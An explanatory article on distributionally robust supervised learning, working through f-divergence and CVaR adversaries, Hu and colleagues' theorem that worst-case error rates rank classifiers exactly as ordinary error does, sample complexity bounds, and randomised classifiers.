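# Does distributionally robust supervised learning give classifiers that withstand a change in the test distribution?

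## Training against the worst reweighting of the data

Supervised learning is machine learning from labelled examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. A classifier is a learned rule that assigns one of a few labels to each input. Most of the theory assumes that the inputs a classifier is used on come from the same source, in the same proportions, as its training examples. This is often false, because people collect training data where it is easy to collect and the world keeps changing afterwards. When the distribution of inputs changes, the classifier's accuracy can fall badly.

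Distributionally robust supervised learning (DRSL) is one response to a possible change in the test distribution. A developer picks the model that does best on its worst distribution within a set distance of the training data, rather than the one that does best on the training data itself. The wider literature on decisions under uncertainty, where the idea is older, calls it distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, use the narrower name when the decision is a choice of prediction function.

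### The minimax objective

Let $p(x,y)$ be the training distribution over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. A model with parameters $\theta$ maps $x$ to a prediction $g_\theta(x)$, and a loss $\ell$ measures how bad the prediction is given the true label. The model's ordinary risk is its expected loss under $p$. Because $p$ is known only through $N$ examples, ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) chooses the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on those examples.

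DRSL puts a game in place of the average. The developer names an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ of test distributions and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(g_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The developer first fixes $\theta$, and then an imaginary adversary who can see the model picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which it does worst. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that if the test distribution is in $\mathcal{Q}$, the expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case value over $\mathcal{Q}$, and that the minimax solution has the smallest such bound. This guarantee is the method's appeal, but it covers only the loss in the formula and the distributions in $\mathcal{Q}$, so its usefulness depends almost entirely on how those two are chosen.

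The usual choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ in this line of work is a ball around $p$. An f-divergence measures how far $q$ lies from $p$ by

$$D_f(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[f(q/p)\big],$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. If $q$ equals $p$, the ratio is one everywhere and the divergence is zero. Taking $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence. The ball then holds every $q$ with $D_f(q\,\|\,p)\le\delta$ that puts no probability where $p$ has none. Since $q$ ranges over distributions of inputs and labels together, this is the joint ball, and the worst expected loss inside it is the adversarial risk.

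There is a simpler way to look at the same object. Write $r=q/p$ for the density ratio. Then $\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_p[r\,\ell]$, so choosing a distribution amounts to choosing a weight for each example's loss. On $N$ training examples with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_N$, the adversary solves

$$\max_{r}\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i\ge 0,\quad \frac1N\sum_i r_i=1,\quad \frac1N\sum_i f(r_i)\le\delta .$$

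The weights cannot be negative and must average one, because $q$ has to be a probability distribution. The radius $\delta$ limits how far the adversary can reweight the data. These constraints don't require similar examples to have similar weights, so, as Hu and colleagues stress, the adversary puts more weight on examples with larger loss.

### Four examples, worked through

This example uses the Pearson divergence with $\delta=0.25$ and a model whose losses on four training examples are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4. The mean loss is 0.50.

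Write each weight as $r_i=1+u_i$. The $u_i$ average zero, their mean square is at most $\delta$, and what the adversary gains over the ordinary mean is the average of $u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this gain is at most $\sqrt\delta$ times the standard deviation $s$ of the losses, and the adversary reaches that limit by making $u_i$ proportional to $\ell_i-\bar\ell$. Hence

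$$r_i = 1+\sqrt{\delta}\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}, \qquad \text{robust loss} = \bar\ell+\sqrt{\delta}\,s .$$

Duchi and Namkoong (2016) give this derivation in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, and it holds as long as no weight is negative. They define the divergence with an extra factor of one half, so their radius for the same ball would be 0.125. Here $s$ is about 0.524, which gives weights of about 0.62, 0.71, 0.81 and 1.86 and a robust loss of 0.76.

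Suppose a second model has losses 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 on the same examples. Its mean loss is 0.55, which is higher than the first model's, so ordinary training selects the first model. But the second model's losses are much more even, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and its robust loss is 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.63. This is lower than the first model's robust loss, so robust training selects the second model. With this divergence, robust training therefore trades some average performance for more even losses, and $\sqrt\delta$ determines how much.

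The formula stops working beyond the radius at which the weight on the easiest example reaches zero, which is about 1.72 for the first model. From a radius of 3 onward, the adversary can put the whole weight of 4 on the hardest example, so the robust loss equals the largest loss, 1.4.

To train a model this way, a developer computes the current losses, solves for the adversarial weights, takes a gradient step on the weighted loss with those weights held fixed, and repeats. With large data sets, even computing the losses takes a lot of computation. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compute the weights within small random batches instead. The robust loss of a batch is lower on average than that of the full data, but the gap shrinks as batches grow, and in their experiments it was already negligible at batches of ten.

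Other divergences spread the weight differently. Under Kullback-Leibler the weights are exponential in the loss,

$$r_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\gamma)}{\frac1N\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\gamma)},$$

where a quick numerical search finds the temperature $\gamma$ that uses up the budget $\delta$ exactly. A smaller $\gamma$ goes with a larger ball. These weights never reach zero, and a single very large loss can take over the whole sum.

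Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ uses a cruder constraint, which lets the adversary choose any weights up to $1/\alpha$ without penalty. It is a limiting case of the f-divergence ball, with $f$ equal to zero up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond. The adversary does best by giving the hardest examples the maximum weight and the rest zero, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. Duchi and Namkoong interpret it as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution, which is why it appeals to people who worry about minorities that nobody has labelled. Conventions differ here too, and Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, count from the other end, so that a level of 0.9 means the worst tenth.

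For the first model the three adversaries compare as follows. The Kullback-Leibler column uses $\gamma=1$, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.17.

| Loss | Pearson, δ = 0.25 | Kullback-Leibler, γ = 1 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 1.86 | 2.10 | 2 |
| Robust loss | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

### Two losses, and the best possible classifier

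Everything so far applies to regression as well as classification. In regression, where the model predicts a number, people commonly train and test with the same loss, such as the squared error. In classification, people care about the share of wrong answers at test time. This share is the average of the 0-1 loss, which is one for a wrong prediction and zero for a right one. The 0-1 loss is useless for gradient-based training because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary. Developers therefore train with a smooth surrogate loss, most commonly cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label.

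If the losses in the example are cross-entropy losses in a task with two labels, the first model gave the correct labels probabilities of about 0.90, 0.82, 0.74 and 0.25, and the second gave them 0.67, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.45. Both models get the first three examples right and the fourth wrong, so robust training changes which model is chosen without changing any of the predictions on these examples. One contrived sample proves nothing in general, but it shows how a model can be more robust in the surrogate loss without being more robust in the 0-1 loss.

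A natural benchmark for the 0-1 loss is the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable label for each input under the training distribution. If 70 per cent of emails with a certain wording are spam, it labels them all as spam and is wrong about 30 per cent of them. No classifier has a lower error rate on the training distribution. But the Bayes classifier is not guaranteed to be robust, and its error rate may well be high on some other distribution.

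Whether training can find the Bayes classifier depends on the model class, the set of rules from which the developer chooses. A class is well-specified if it contains the true relation between inputs and labels, which for the 0-1 loss means that it contains the Bayes classifier. Otherwise it is misspecified. Suppose the patients at risk from some drug are those whose blood pressure is either very low or very high. A model with a single threshold on blood pressure is misspecified because it gets one end of the range wrong wherever the threshold is. Which end is better to get wrong depends on the proportions of the patients. A model with two thresholds is well-specified and avoids this trade-off because it can get both ends right.

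### What can change between training and use

In a covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes. For example, a hospital that trained a classifier on scans of mostly young patients might begin to treat older ones, while the probability of disease given a particular scan stays the same.

In a subpopulation shift, the proportions of groups in the data change, but the distribution within each group stays the same. Hu and colleagues give the example of the label "flu", which covers types A, B and C. The mix of types may change from one winter to the next, while patients with type A look the same as before. The groups may also be the labels themselves, as when spam rises from a tenth of all mail to half.

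In a conditional shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes. For example, if a clinic lowers the blood test reading at which it diagnoses a condition, the same result can get a different label.

The joint ball is very permissive because it allows all of these at once, in any mixture that stays within its radius. In the example of emails that are 70 per cent spam, moving to an even split gives a Pearson divergence of $0.04/0.7+0.04/0.3$, or about 0.19. If every input had 70-30 labels, an adversary with a radius of 0.25 could therefore make this change at every input simultaneously and leave the labels with no relation to the predictions of the Bayes classifier. Duchi and Namkoong accordingly describe their formulation as more conservative than most methods for adapting to a new domain, which deal only with changes in the inputs.

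An adversary that reweights the data cannot add new cases. A Wasserstein ball, which is defined by how far probability has to move, does allow new cases. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, study a version in which examples may move to inputs absent from the training data but must keep their labels.

### Two reasons for a radius

In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the general idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. For decades researchers mostly followed Scarf in defining the uncertainty set by such moments. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so a set defined this way always contains some that a decent amount of data would rule out. A ball of distributions around the observed data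 avoids this because its radius can shrink to zero.

Hu and colleagues credit the f-divergence ball to J. Andrew Bagnell's 2005 work on supervised learning and to Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues in operations research. The latter group's *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (a 2011 discussion paper, published in *Management Science* in 2013) treats the ball as a confidence region. The true probabilities are fixed but unknown, the sample gives an estimate of them, and the ball should be just large enough to contain them with, say, 95 per cent confidence. For the Pearson divergence, the required radius is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution divided by the sample size $N$. The distribution has one degree of freedom for each probability that is free to vary.

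Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) showed in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* that, under regularity conditions, one degree of freedom is enough if the aim is only a confidence interval for the lowest expected loss that any decision can reach. This holds however many outcomes there are. The 95 per cent quantile of the chi-squared distribution is then 3.84. With a thousand examples the radius is 0.0038, which adds about 0.03 to the mean for losses with the spread of the first model above. With a hundred thousand examples the addition is 0.003. The ball should shrink towards nothing as data accumulate, because it guards only against sampling error and the test distribution is still assumed to be $p$.

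A fixed radius has a different purpose. The developer expects the test distribution to differ from $p$, and more data from $p$ does not reduce that concern. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues use $\delta=0.5$ whatever the sample size, which is over a hundred times the confidence radius for a thousand examples. A theorem that robust training gives good confidence bounds on the ordinary risk is no evidence that it protects against a change of distribution. It is easy to cite a result about one kind of method in support of the other because their formulas are nearly identical.

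It is also much harder to choose a fixed radius, because examples from $p$ don't show how far away next year's distribution will be. Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of $f$ and radius an open question and offer rules of thumb, such as sorting the data by the value being predicted, dividing it into slices, holding out part of each, and keeping the settings that do best on the worst slice. Protection against large shifts can also require more data. They show that when the divergence grows slowly, and so allows very large weights, the error in estimating the robust optimum shrinks more slowly than the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size. For an $f$ that grows like $t^{1.5}$, the rate is about one over the cube root.

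Researchers are still studying these objectives. Futami and Fujisawa prove bounds on how far CVaR and divergence-ball objectives can differ between training and fresh data. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses adversarial weights in language model training, applying them to groups of prompts sorted by current difficulty.

In 2018, Hu and colleagues asked whether training a classifier with a surrogate loss against the worst distribution in a joint ball of fixed radius keeps its error rate lower under a changed distribution than ordinary training does. They proved that, under assumptions about the loss and the model class, the method yields the classifier that is best for the training distribution. They attributed this to using different losses in training and testing, and to letting the adversary reweight every example separately.

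## Why the worst case changes nothing when mistakes are counted

Hu and colleagues proved that if a developer could minimise the 0-1 loss without a surrogate, doing so against the worst distribution in a joint ball would give the same result as minimising the ordinary error rate.

Their Theorem 1 compares two classifiers under a joint ball of fixed radius $\delta>0$. If the first has an adversarial risk below 1, its adversarial risk is lower than the second's exactly when its error rate on the training distribution is lower. If the first has an adversarial risk of 1, so does every classifier with an equal or higher error rate. Both statements also hold on a finite sample, with averages in place of expectations. A classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest adversarial risk, for every radius and every f-divergence.

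### The adversary needs only two weights

Suppose a fixed classifier makes 10 mistakes on 100 examples. For the adversary, the examples then differ only in whether the classifier got them right.

Suppose the adversary gives five of the mistakes a weight of 2 and the other five a weight of 4. If it gives all ten a weight of 3 instead, the total weight on mistakes stays the same, so the reweighted loss does too, and the weights still average one. But the divergence goes down. With the Pearson divergence, $f(2)=1$ and $f(4)=9$, which average 5, while $f(3)$ is only 4. For any convex $f$, the average of the values is at least the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so evening out the weights never increases the divergence. The same holds for the 90 correct answers, so an adversary that uses one weight for all mistakes and another for all correct answers does as well as any other. Aigner-Horev,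 Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) prove this step in a few lines in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*.

Two weights that must average one leave a single free number. Let $e$ be the classifier's error rate on the training distribution, and let $e'$ be the error rate to which the adversary wants to raise it. The mistakes then need the weight $e'/e$ and the correct answers need $(1-e')/(1-e)$. The adversary can afford this if

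$$e\,f\!\left(\frac{e'}{e}\right)+(1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-e'}{1-e}\right)\le\delta ,$$

and the adversarial risk is the largest $e'$ that satisfies the condition. Apart from $f$ and $\delta$, which the developer has fixed, the only thing in it is $e$. It makes no difference which examples the classifier gets wrong, or how similar they are to one another.

We still need to show that the adversarial risk increases with $e$. Take two classifiers with error rates $e_1<e_2$, and suppose the adversary can raise the first to at most $e_1'$, which is below 1. If $e_2$ is already at least $e_1'$, the second classifier is as bad as that before any reweighting, and the adversary can still make it worse. Otherwise $e_2$ lies between $e_1$ and $e_1'$. Raising the second classifier's error rate to $e_1'$ then takes weights closer to one, so it uses less than $\delta$, and the adversary can use the rest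 to raise the error rate above $e_1'$. In both cases the second classifier has the higher adversarial risk.

The argument holds only until the worst-case error rate reaches 1, the highest possible value. At that point the adversary gives every correct answer a weight of zero, so the test distribution consists entirely of the classifier's mistakes. The adversary needs an even smaller change to the distribution to do this to a classifier that makes more mistakes, so all such classifiers tie at 1.

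The reduction predates its use in machine learning. Aigner-Horev and colleagues trace it to operations research on chance constraints, which require the probability of a bad event, such as a power shortage, to stay below a set limit. There too, the worst-case probability over a divergence ball depends on the event only through its ordinary probability. A planner can therefore ignore the ball and set a stricter limit on the ordinary probability.

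### How far an error rate can rise

For the Pearson divergence the condition has a simple solution. With $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ its two terms are $(e'-e)^2/e$ and $(e'-e)^2/(1-e)$, which add up to $(e'-e)^2/(e(1-e))$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$e' = e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)} ,$$

which reaches 1 at $e=1/(1+\delta)$ and stays there. With $\delta=0.5$, an error rate of 10 per cent becomes about 31 per cent, and 20 per cent becomes about 48. The ceiling comes at an error rate of two thirds.

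This is the earlier formula, the mean loss plus $\sqrt\delta$ times the standard deviation, because 0-1 losses with mean $e$ have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$. With the 0-1 loss, however, robust training can't make the losses more even by accepting a higher mean, because two classifiers with the same error rate have equally uneven losses.

CVaR at level $\alpha$ is simpler still. The adversary gives every mistake the maximum weight of $1/\alpha$ until it runs out of mistakes or reaches a share $\alpha$ of the data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, write the result as

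$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\!\left(1,\frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence the condition has no such closed solution, but a numerical search finds $e'$ easily. The table shows all three.

| Ordinary error rate | Pearson, δ = 0.5 | Kullback-Leibler, δ = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 1% |
| 1% | 8% | 22% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 48% | 66% | 100% |

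The three adversaries differ a lot in how much they raise the error rate. The Kullback-Leibler one raises low error rates especially sharply, turning one mistake in a thousand into roughly one in eight. But no column decreases as the error rate increases, so a classifier with more mistakes never does better than one with fewer under any of the three.

In the CVaR column, classifiers with 10 and 20 per cent errors both score the maximum of 100 per cent at level 0.1. Zhai and colleagues show that CVaR and ordinary error have the same best classifiers if some classifier in the class has an error rate below $\alpha$. If none does, every classifier in the class has a CVaR of 100 per cent, so all of them minimise it, including the one that ordinary training gives.

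### A wrong model class does not help

The proof holds for any model class, including all measurable functions, linear rules or a particular neural network, as long as each classifier gives a fixed answer for each input. The class doesn't have to contain the Bayes classifier. This is perhaps the least intuitive part of the theorem, because a misspecified class forces a choice about which examples to misclassify, and one might expect robust training to make that choice differently.

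Suppose 5 per cent of patients are at risk because their blood pressure is very low, 8 per cent are at risk because it is very high, and the other 87 per cent are not at risk. A rule with a single threshold can identify only one of the two at-risk groups. It is wrong about 5 per cent of patients if it identifies the high group and 8 per cent if it identifies the low group, so ordinary training selects the rule that identifies the high group. Under a Pearson ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case error rates of the two rules are about 20 per cent and 27 per cent, so robust training selects the same rule and also misses the patients with very low blood pressure.

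The minimax comparison can favour a rule that does worse on a particular population in the ball. Suppose the low group doubles to 10 per cent while the high group shrinks to 4. The first rule is then wrong about 10 per cent of patients and the second about only 4 per cent, so the clinic would have been better off with the second. This population lies well inside the ball, at a Pearson divergence of about 0.07, but it does not affect the choice because the adversary picks a different population for each rule. Against the second rule it raises the high group to 27 per cent, and the minimax comparison is between that error rate and the first rule's worst case of 20 per cent.

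Theorem 1 concerns the worst case for each classifier separately, so the ordinary classifier need not be the best one for a particular shifted population, and in this example it isn't. A misspecified class can matter when something limits the adversary's choice of examples, but it doesn't matter with the full joint ball and the 0-1 loss.

### Choosing and reporting models

The theorem matters in practice because developers routinely use the 0-1 loss to compare finished models, even though few people minimise it in training.

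Hu and colleagues apply this result to hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the strength of regularisation (a penalty on complicated models). Suppose a developer trains one model for each of several settings and keeps the one with the lowest worst-case error rate on validation data. Below the ceiling, that is always the model with the lowest ordinary validation error. The same is true when choosing an architecture, when to stop training, or even the radius used in training. A developer who tries ten radii and validates each model against an adversary to find the most robust one is therefore still selecting for ordinary accuracy.

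Published comparisons have the same problem. If method A has a lower test error than method B, then its worst-case test error over any f-divergence ball is also lower, or both worst-case errors are at their maximum. Reporting worst-case test errors therefore adds no evidence about which method is more robust. For this reason, Hu and colleagues left them out of their results and instead reported the structural adversarial risk, in which the adversary can change only the proportions of named groups.

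The worst-case figure has one legitimate use, as a guarantee. Given a classifier's error rate, one can calculate an upper limit on its error rate under every distribution in the ball, without further training or testing. This works for both ordinary and robustly trained classifiers. However, the guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of the error rate, and small error rates are hard to estimate. With 10 mistakes in 10,000 test examples, the Pearson worst-case figure at radius 0.5 is 2.3 per cent; with 20 mistakes, it is 3.4 per cent.

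Switching to another summary of the losses rarely helps. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) shows that many criteria besides the divergence ball reduce to the error rate when each loss is 0 or 1. In the simplest case, the criterion is the average of some function $h$ of the loss. This average equals $h(0)+e\,(h(1)-h(0))$, where $e$ is the error rate. It is linear in $e$, so the classifier that minimises it makes either the fewest mistakes or the most, whatever $h$ is. Quantiles of the loss behave similarly. The 95th percentile, for instance, is 0 for a classifier that is right at least 95 per cent of the time and 1 for any other.

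Another of Holland's cases is the tilted risk, which emphasises large losses by averaging their exponentials. With a tilt of $\gamma>0$ it becomes

$$\frac1\gamma\log\big(1+e\,(\exp(\gamma)-1)\big),$$

which again rises steadily with $e$. Measures of spread alone do depart from this pattern, but not in a useful direction. The variance $e(1-e)$ is zero for a classifier that is always right and also for one that is always wrong. Holland proves a similar result for a family of lopsided variances, whose best classifiers are those with either the lowest or the highest error rate in the class.

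All of these results come from scoring each answer as either right or wrong. They would also apply to any other pass-or-fail score, such as whether a program passes its tests, if a single system gives one fixed result per case.

### The same classifier, but a more demanding guarantee

The best classifier is the same for both objectives, but it can take far more data to be sure of a low worst-case error rate than of a low ordinary one. In August 2026, Aigner-Horev and colleagues worked out how much more.

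They use the standard framework of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which concerns how many examples a learner needs so that, with high probability and whatever the data distribution, its risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the class. This number depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Linear rules on two features, for example, have a VC dimension of three.

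The adversary's ball comes from the Cressie-Read family of divergences,

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)},\qquad k>1,$$

in which a smaller $k$ makes large weights cheaper. For $k=2$ this is $(t-1)^2/2$, half the Pearson divergence as defined above. A radius $\rho$ in their results therefore corresponds to a Pearson radius of $\delta=2\rho$, and the ceiling is at $1/(1+2\rho)$. As $k$ approaches 1, the family approaches Kullback-Leibler.

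Write $k_\star=k/(k-1)$ and let $\eta$ be the permitted probability of failure. If some classifier in the class makes no mistakes at all (the realisable case), the necessary number of examples is of the order

$$\max\left\{\frac1\varepsilon,\;\frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{k_\star}}\right\}\big(d+\log(1/\eta)\big).$$

Without that assumption (the agnostic case) it is

$$\max\left\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\;\frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{\max(k_\star,2)}}\right\}\big(d+\log(1/\eta)\big),$$

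up to logarithmic factors. With $\rho=0$ both formulas give the known rates for ordinary learning. For a fixed positive radius, the number of examples grows as follows when $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

| Guarantee | Some classifier is perfect | No such assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Worst case, $k=3$ | $1/\varepsilon^{1.5}$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Worst case, $k=2$ (Pearson) | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
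| Worst case, $k=1.5$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ |

Ordinary training attains all the worst-case rates up to logarithmic factors. A classifier with the fewest mistakes on the sample also has the lowest adversarial risk on the sample, so a learner that minimises mistakes is already a robust learner. The lower bounds rule out any substantially better method, however it uses the adversary. The guarantee requires extra data whether training is ordinary or robust.

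A worst-case target requires more data because the worst-case error rises very steeply with the ordinary error near zero. For a Pearson radius of 0.5, a worst-case error of at most 10 per cent requires an ordinary error of at most about 1.5 per cent, while a worst case of 1 per cent requires an ordinary error below 0.02 per cent. A target ten times stricter thus requires an ordinary error almost eighty times lower. When a perfect classifier exists, the error of ordinary training falls roughly in proportion to $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so the stricter target also requires almost eighty times as much data.

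In the agnostic case, even the best classifier may be wrong 10 per cent of the time. The curve of worst-case error against ordinary error is much flatter there, with a slope of about 2, so one extra percentage point of ordinary error adds about two points to the worst-case error. This doubles the required precision but doesn't change the dependence on $\varepsilon$.

The part of the curve that matters most depends on $k$. A learner can estimate an error rate $e$ from a sample to within about $\sqrt{e\,d/n}$, so the absolute inaccuracy is smaller at low error rates. But the curve is steeper there, with a slope of order $(\rho/e)^{1/k}$, which magnifies the inaccuracy. Multiplying the inaccuracy by the slope gives a quantity proportional to $e^{1/2-1/k}$. For $k$ above 2 this quantity grows with $e$, so moderate error rates determine how much data the learner needs, and the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$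 rate still holds. For $k$ below 2 it is largest near zero, where the curve is steep, and the rate gets worse.

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Sample Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning under chi-square divergence*, showed for the Pearson case that a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning, and also necessary when the radius is small. Their upper bound on the sample size in the agnostic case grew like $1/\varepsilon^4$. Aigner-Horev and colleagues reduced this to $1/\varepsilon^2$ by tracking how steep the curve is at each error rate.

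The Kullback-Leibler ball was left as an open problem, and it looks much worse. For a small ordinary error $e$, the worst-case error is about $\rho/\log(1/e)$, which falls extremely slowly as $e$ shrinks. With a radius of 0.5, a worst-case error of 1 per cent would need an ordinary error below one in $10^{24}$. No test set could confirm that, so for practical purposes a Kullback-Leibler ball of this size offers no strong guarantee for any classifier that might make a mistake.

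### Classifiers that answer at random

The theorem assumes that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues showed that a randomised classifier, which does not meet this assumption, can avoid the theorem's conclusion. Its expected loss on an example can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the adversary no longer faces only two kinds of example, those classified correctly and those misclassified.

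Their illustration uses five models that are each 90 per cent accurate. Each one alone has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.1, because its mistakes fill the worst tenth of the data. Suppose that at least four of the five are right on every example, and a developer picks one at random for each prediction. The mixture is still right 90 per cent of the time, but half of the examples have an expected loss of 0.2 and the other half have none, so the CVaR falls to 0.2.

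They also prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error $e$. The adversary's weights cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, so the expected loss cannot exceed $e/\alpha$ or 1, whichever is lower. A deterministic classifier always reaches this limit, but a randomised one may stay below it.

The gain depends on the adversary having to choose its weights before the random draw. The mixture makes as many mistakes as a single model, so a tenth of the people still get a wrong answer. But before the draw, the risk is spread over half of all the people, who each face a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer, whereas a single model is certain to be wrong for a tenth of them. Comparing accuracy can't settle whether that is fairer.

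The example also favours randomisation more than most real cases would. If at least four of the five models are right on every input, a majority vote among them makes no mistakes, so this deterministic classifier has a CVaR of zero. The example works because the models fail on different inputs, and voting makes better use of this than a random draw does.

In *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, Leblanc and Germain (2025) recall a classical bound: a weighted majority vote is wrong at most twice as often as the random mixture with the same weights. The bound holds for any data distribution, including every one the adversary can choose, so the vote's worst-case error is at most double the mixture's. If the developer's model class includes such votes, randomisation can at best halve the worst-case error that ordinary minimisation of mistakes achieves.

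The factor of two can occur. If every email is 70 per cent likely to be spam, as in the earlier example, the Bayes classifier is wrong on 30 per cent of emails, so its CVaR at level 0.3 is 1. A coin toss has an expected loss of 0.5 on every email, so its CVaR is 0.5, even though it is wrong on half of them.

To find good mixtures, Zhai and colleagues used boosting, a family of methods that train a series of models, each on data reweighted towards the mistakes of earlier ones. Their algorithm, α-AdaLPBoost, starts with equal weights on all examples. It trains a model, multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by a constant factor, and trains the next model on the new weights. After the last round, a linear programme on validation data finds the mixing probabilities with the lowest CVaR at the chosen level. A developer who later wants a different level can solve the linear programme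 again without training new models.

If every model in the series has a weighted error of at most $g$, then with enough models the CVaR on the training data comes arbitrarily close to $g$. For 50,000 examples and a gap below 0.1, the guarantee requires at least 500 models, but the experiments showed little further progress after about 30. Training 30 models took three to six times as long as training one ordinary model, because the 30 start from a common, partly trained network and need only short further training.

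Zhai and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, and on three image collections, CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran each experiment five times. At small $\alpha$, the mixtures had a much lower CVaR on test data than a single model trained in the ordinary way. At large $\alpha$, the mixtures and the single model had nearly equal CVaR, because the linear programme put almost all the probability on the first model in the mixture, which was trained in the ordinary way.

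Some of the gain at small $\alpha$ follows from the definition of CVaR. A deterministic model has a CVaR of 1 whenever $\alpha$ is below its error rate, so almost any mixture of models that fail on different examples will score lower. A majority vote of the same models would have been a stronger baseline, but the comparison didn't include one. Zhai and colleagues also observed that the mixtures did better on the worst examples by becoming less accurate on the majority group.

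Random answers are also awkward in practice. Zhai and colleagues themselves point out that someone whose credit card application fails can keep applying until one is approved by chance. Leblanc and Germain note that in breast cancer diagnosis a patient needs one consistent answer, and that predictions that vary at random would erode trust and violate medical protocols.

A developer could make the random draw once for each person and keep the result, so that reapplying changes nothing. But *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reports that an earlier method for turning a random classifier into a fixed one typically gives similar people very different predictions. Fixing the draws also makes the classifier deterministic again, so an adversary that can reweight individual people has a definite set of mistakes to concentrate on, and the worst case depends only on the error rate.

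## What robust training does to a smooth loss

Theorem 1 relies on the 0-1 loss having only two values. A surrogate loss has many, so an adversary can treat a confident mistake differently from a narrow one. This is why robust training could select the second model in the example with four training points. Hu and colleagues proved two more theorems about what remains of this effect when classifiers are judged only by their predicted labels.

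### How a smooth loss finds the right label

Suppose there are two labels, +1 and −1, and the model gives each input a real-valued score whose sign is the predicted label. The margin $z$ is the score multiplied by the true label, so it is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. Cross-entropy then becomes the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Another well-known surrogate is the exponential loss $e^{-z}$.

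If 70 per cent of emails with a certain wording are spam and the model gives them all the score $s$, their expected logistic loss is

$$0.7\log(1+e^{-s})+0.3\log(1+e^{s}),$$

which is lowest at $s=\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The exponential loss has its minimum at half that score, about 0.42. Both scores are positive, so both losses lead to the label "spam", which is also what the Bayes classifier predicts. A loss is classification-calibrated if this works for any probability, so that the best score at an input always has the sign of the more probable label.

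*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) restates the known result that a convex loss depending only on the margin is calibrated exactly when its slope is negative at a margin of zero. The slope there is −0.5 for the logistic loss and −1 for the exponential loss, so both are calibrated.

Calibration concerns one input at a time. It guarantees the Bayes classifier if the model can give every input its own best score, which a linear model, for example, usually can't.

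### Robust training with any function allowed

Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues adds the adversary to this ideal setting, in which the developer knows the training distribution exactly and can use any measurable function as a model. The theorem also assumes that the function $f$ in the divergence is differentiable and that the loss is calibrated and treats all labels alike. Under these assumptions, the robust classifier predicts the same label as the Bayes classifier of the training distribution at every input the adversary gives any weight.

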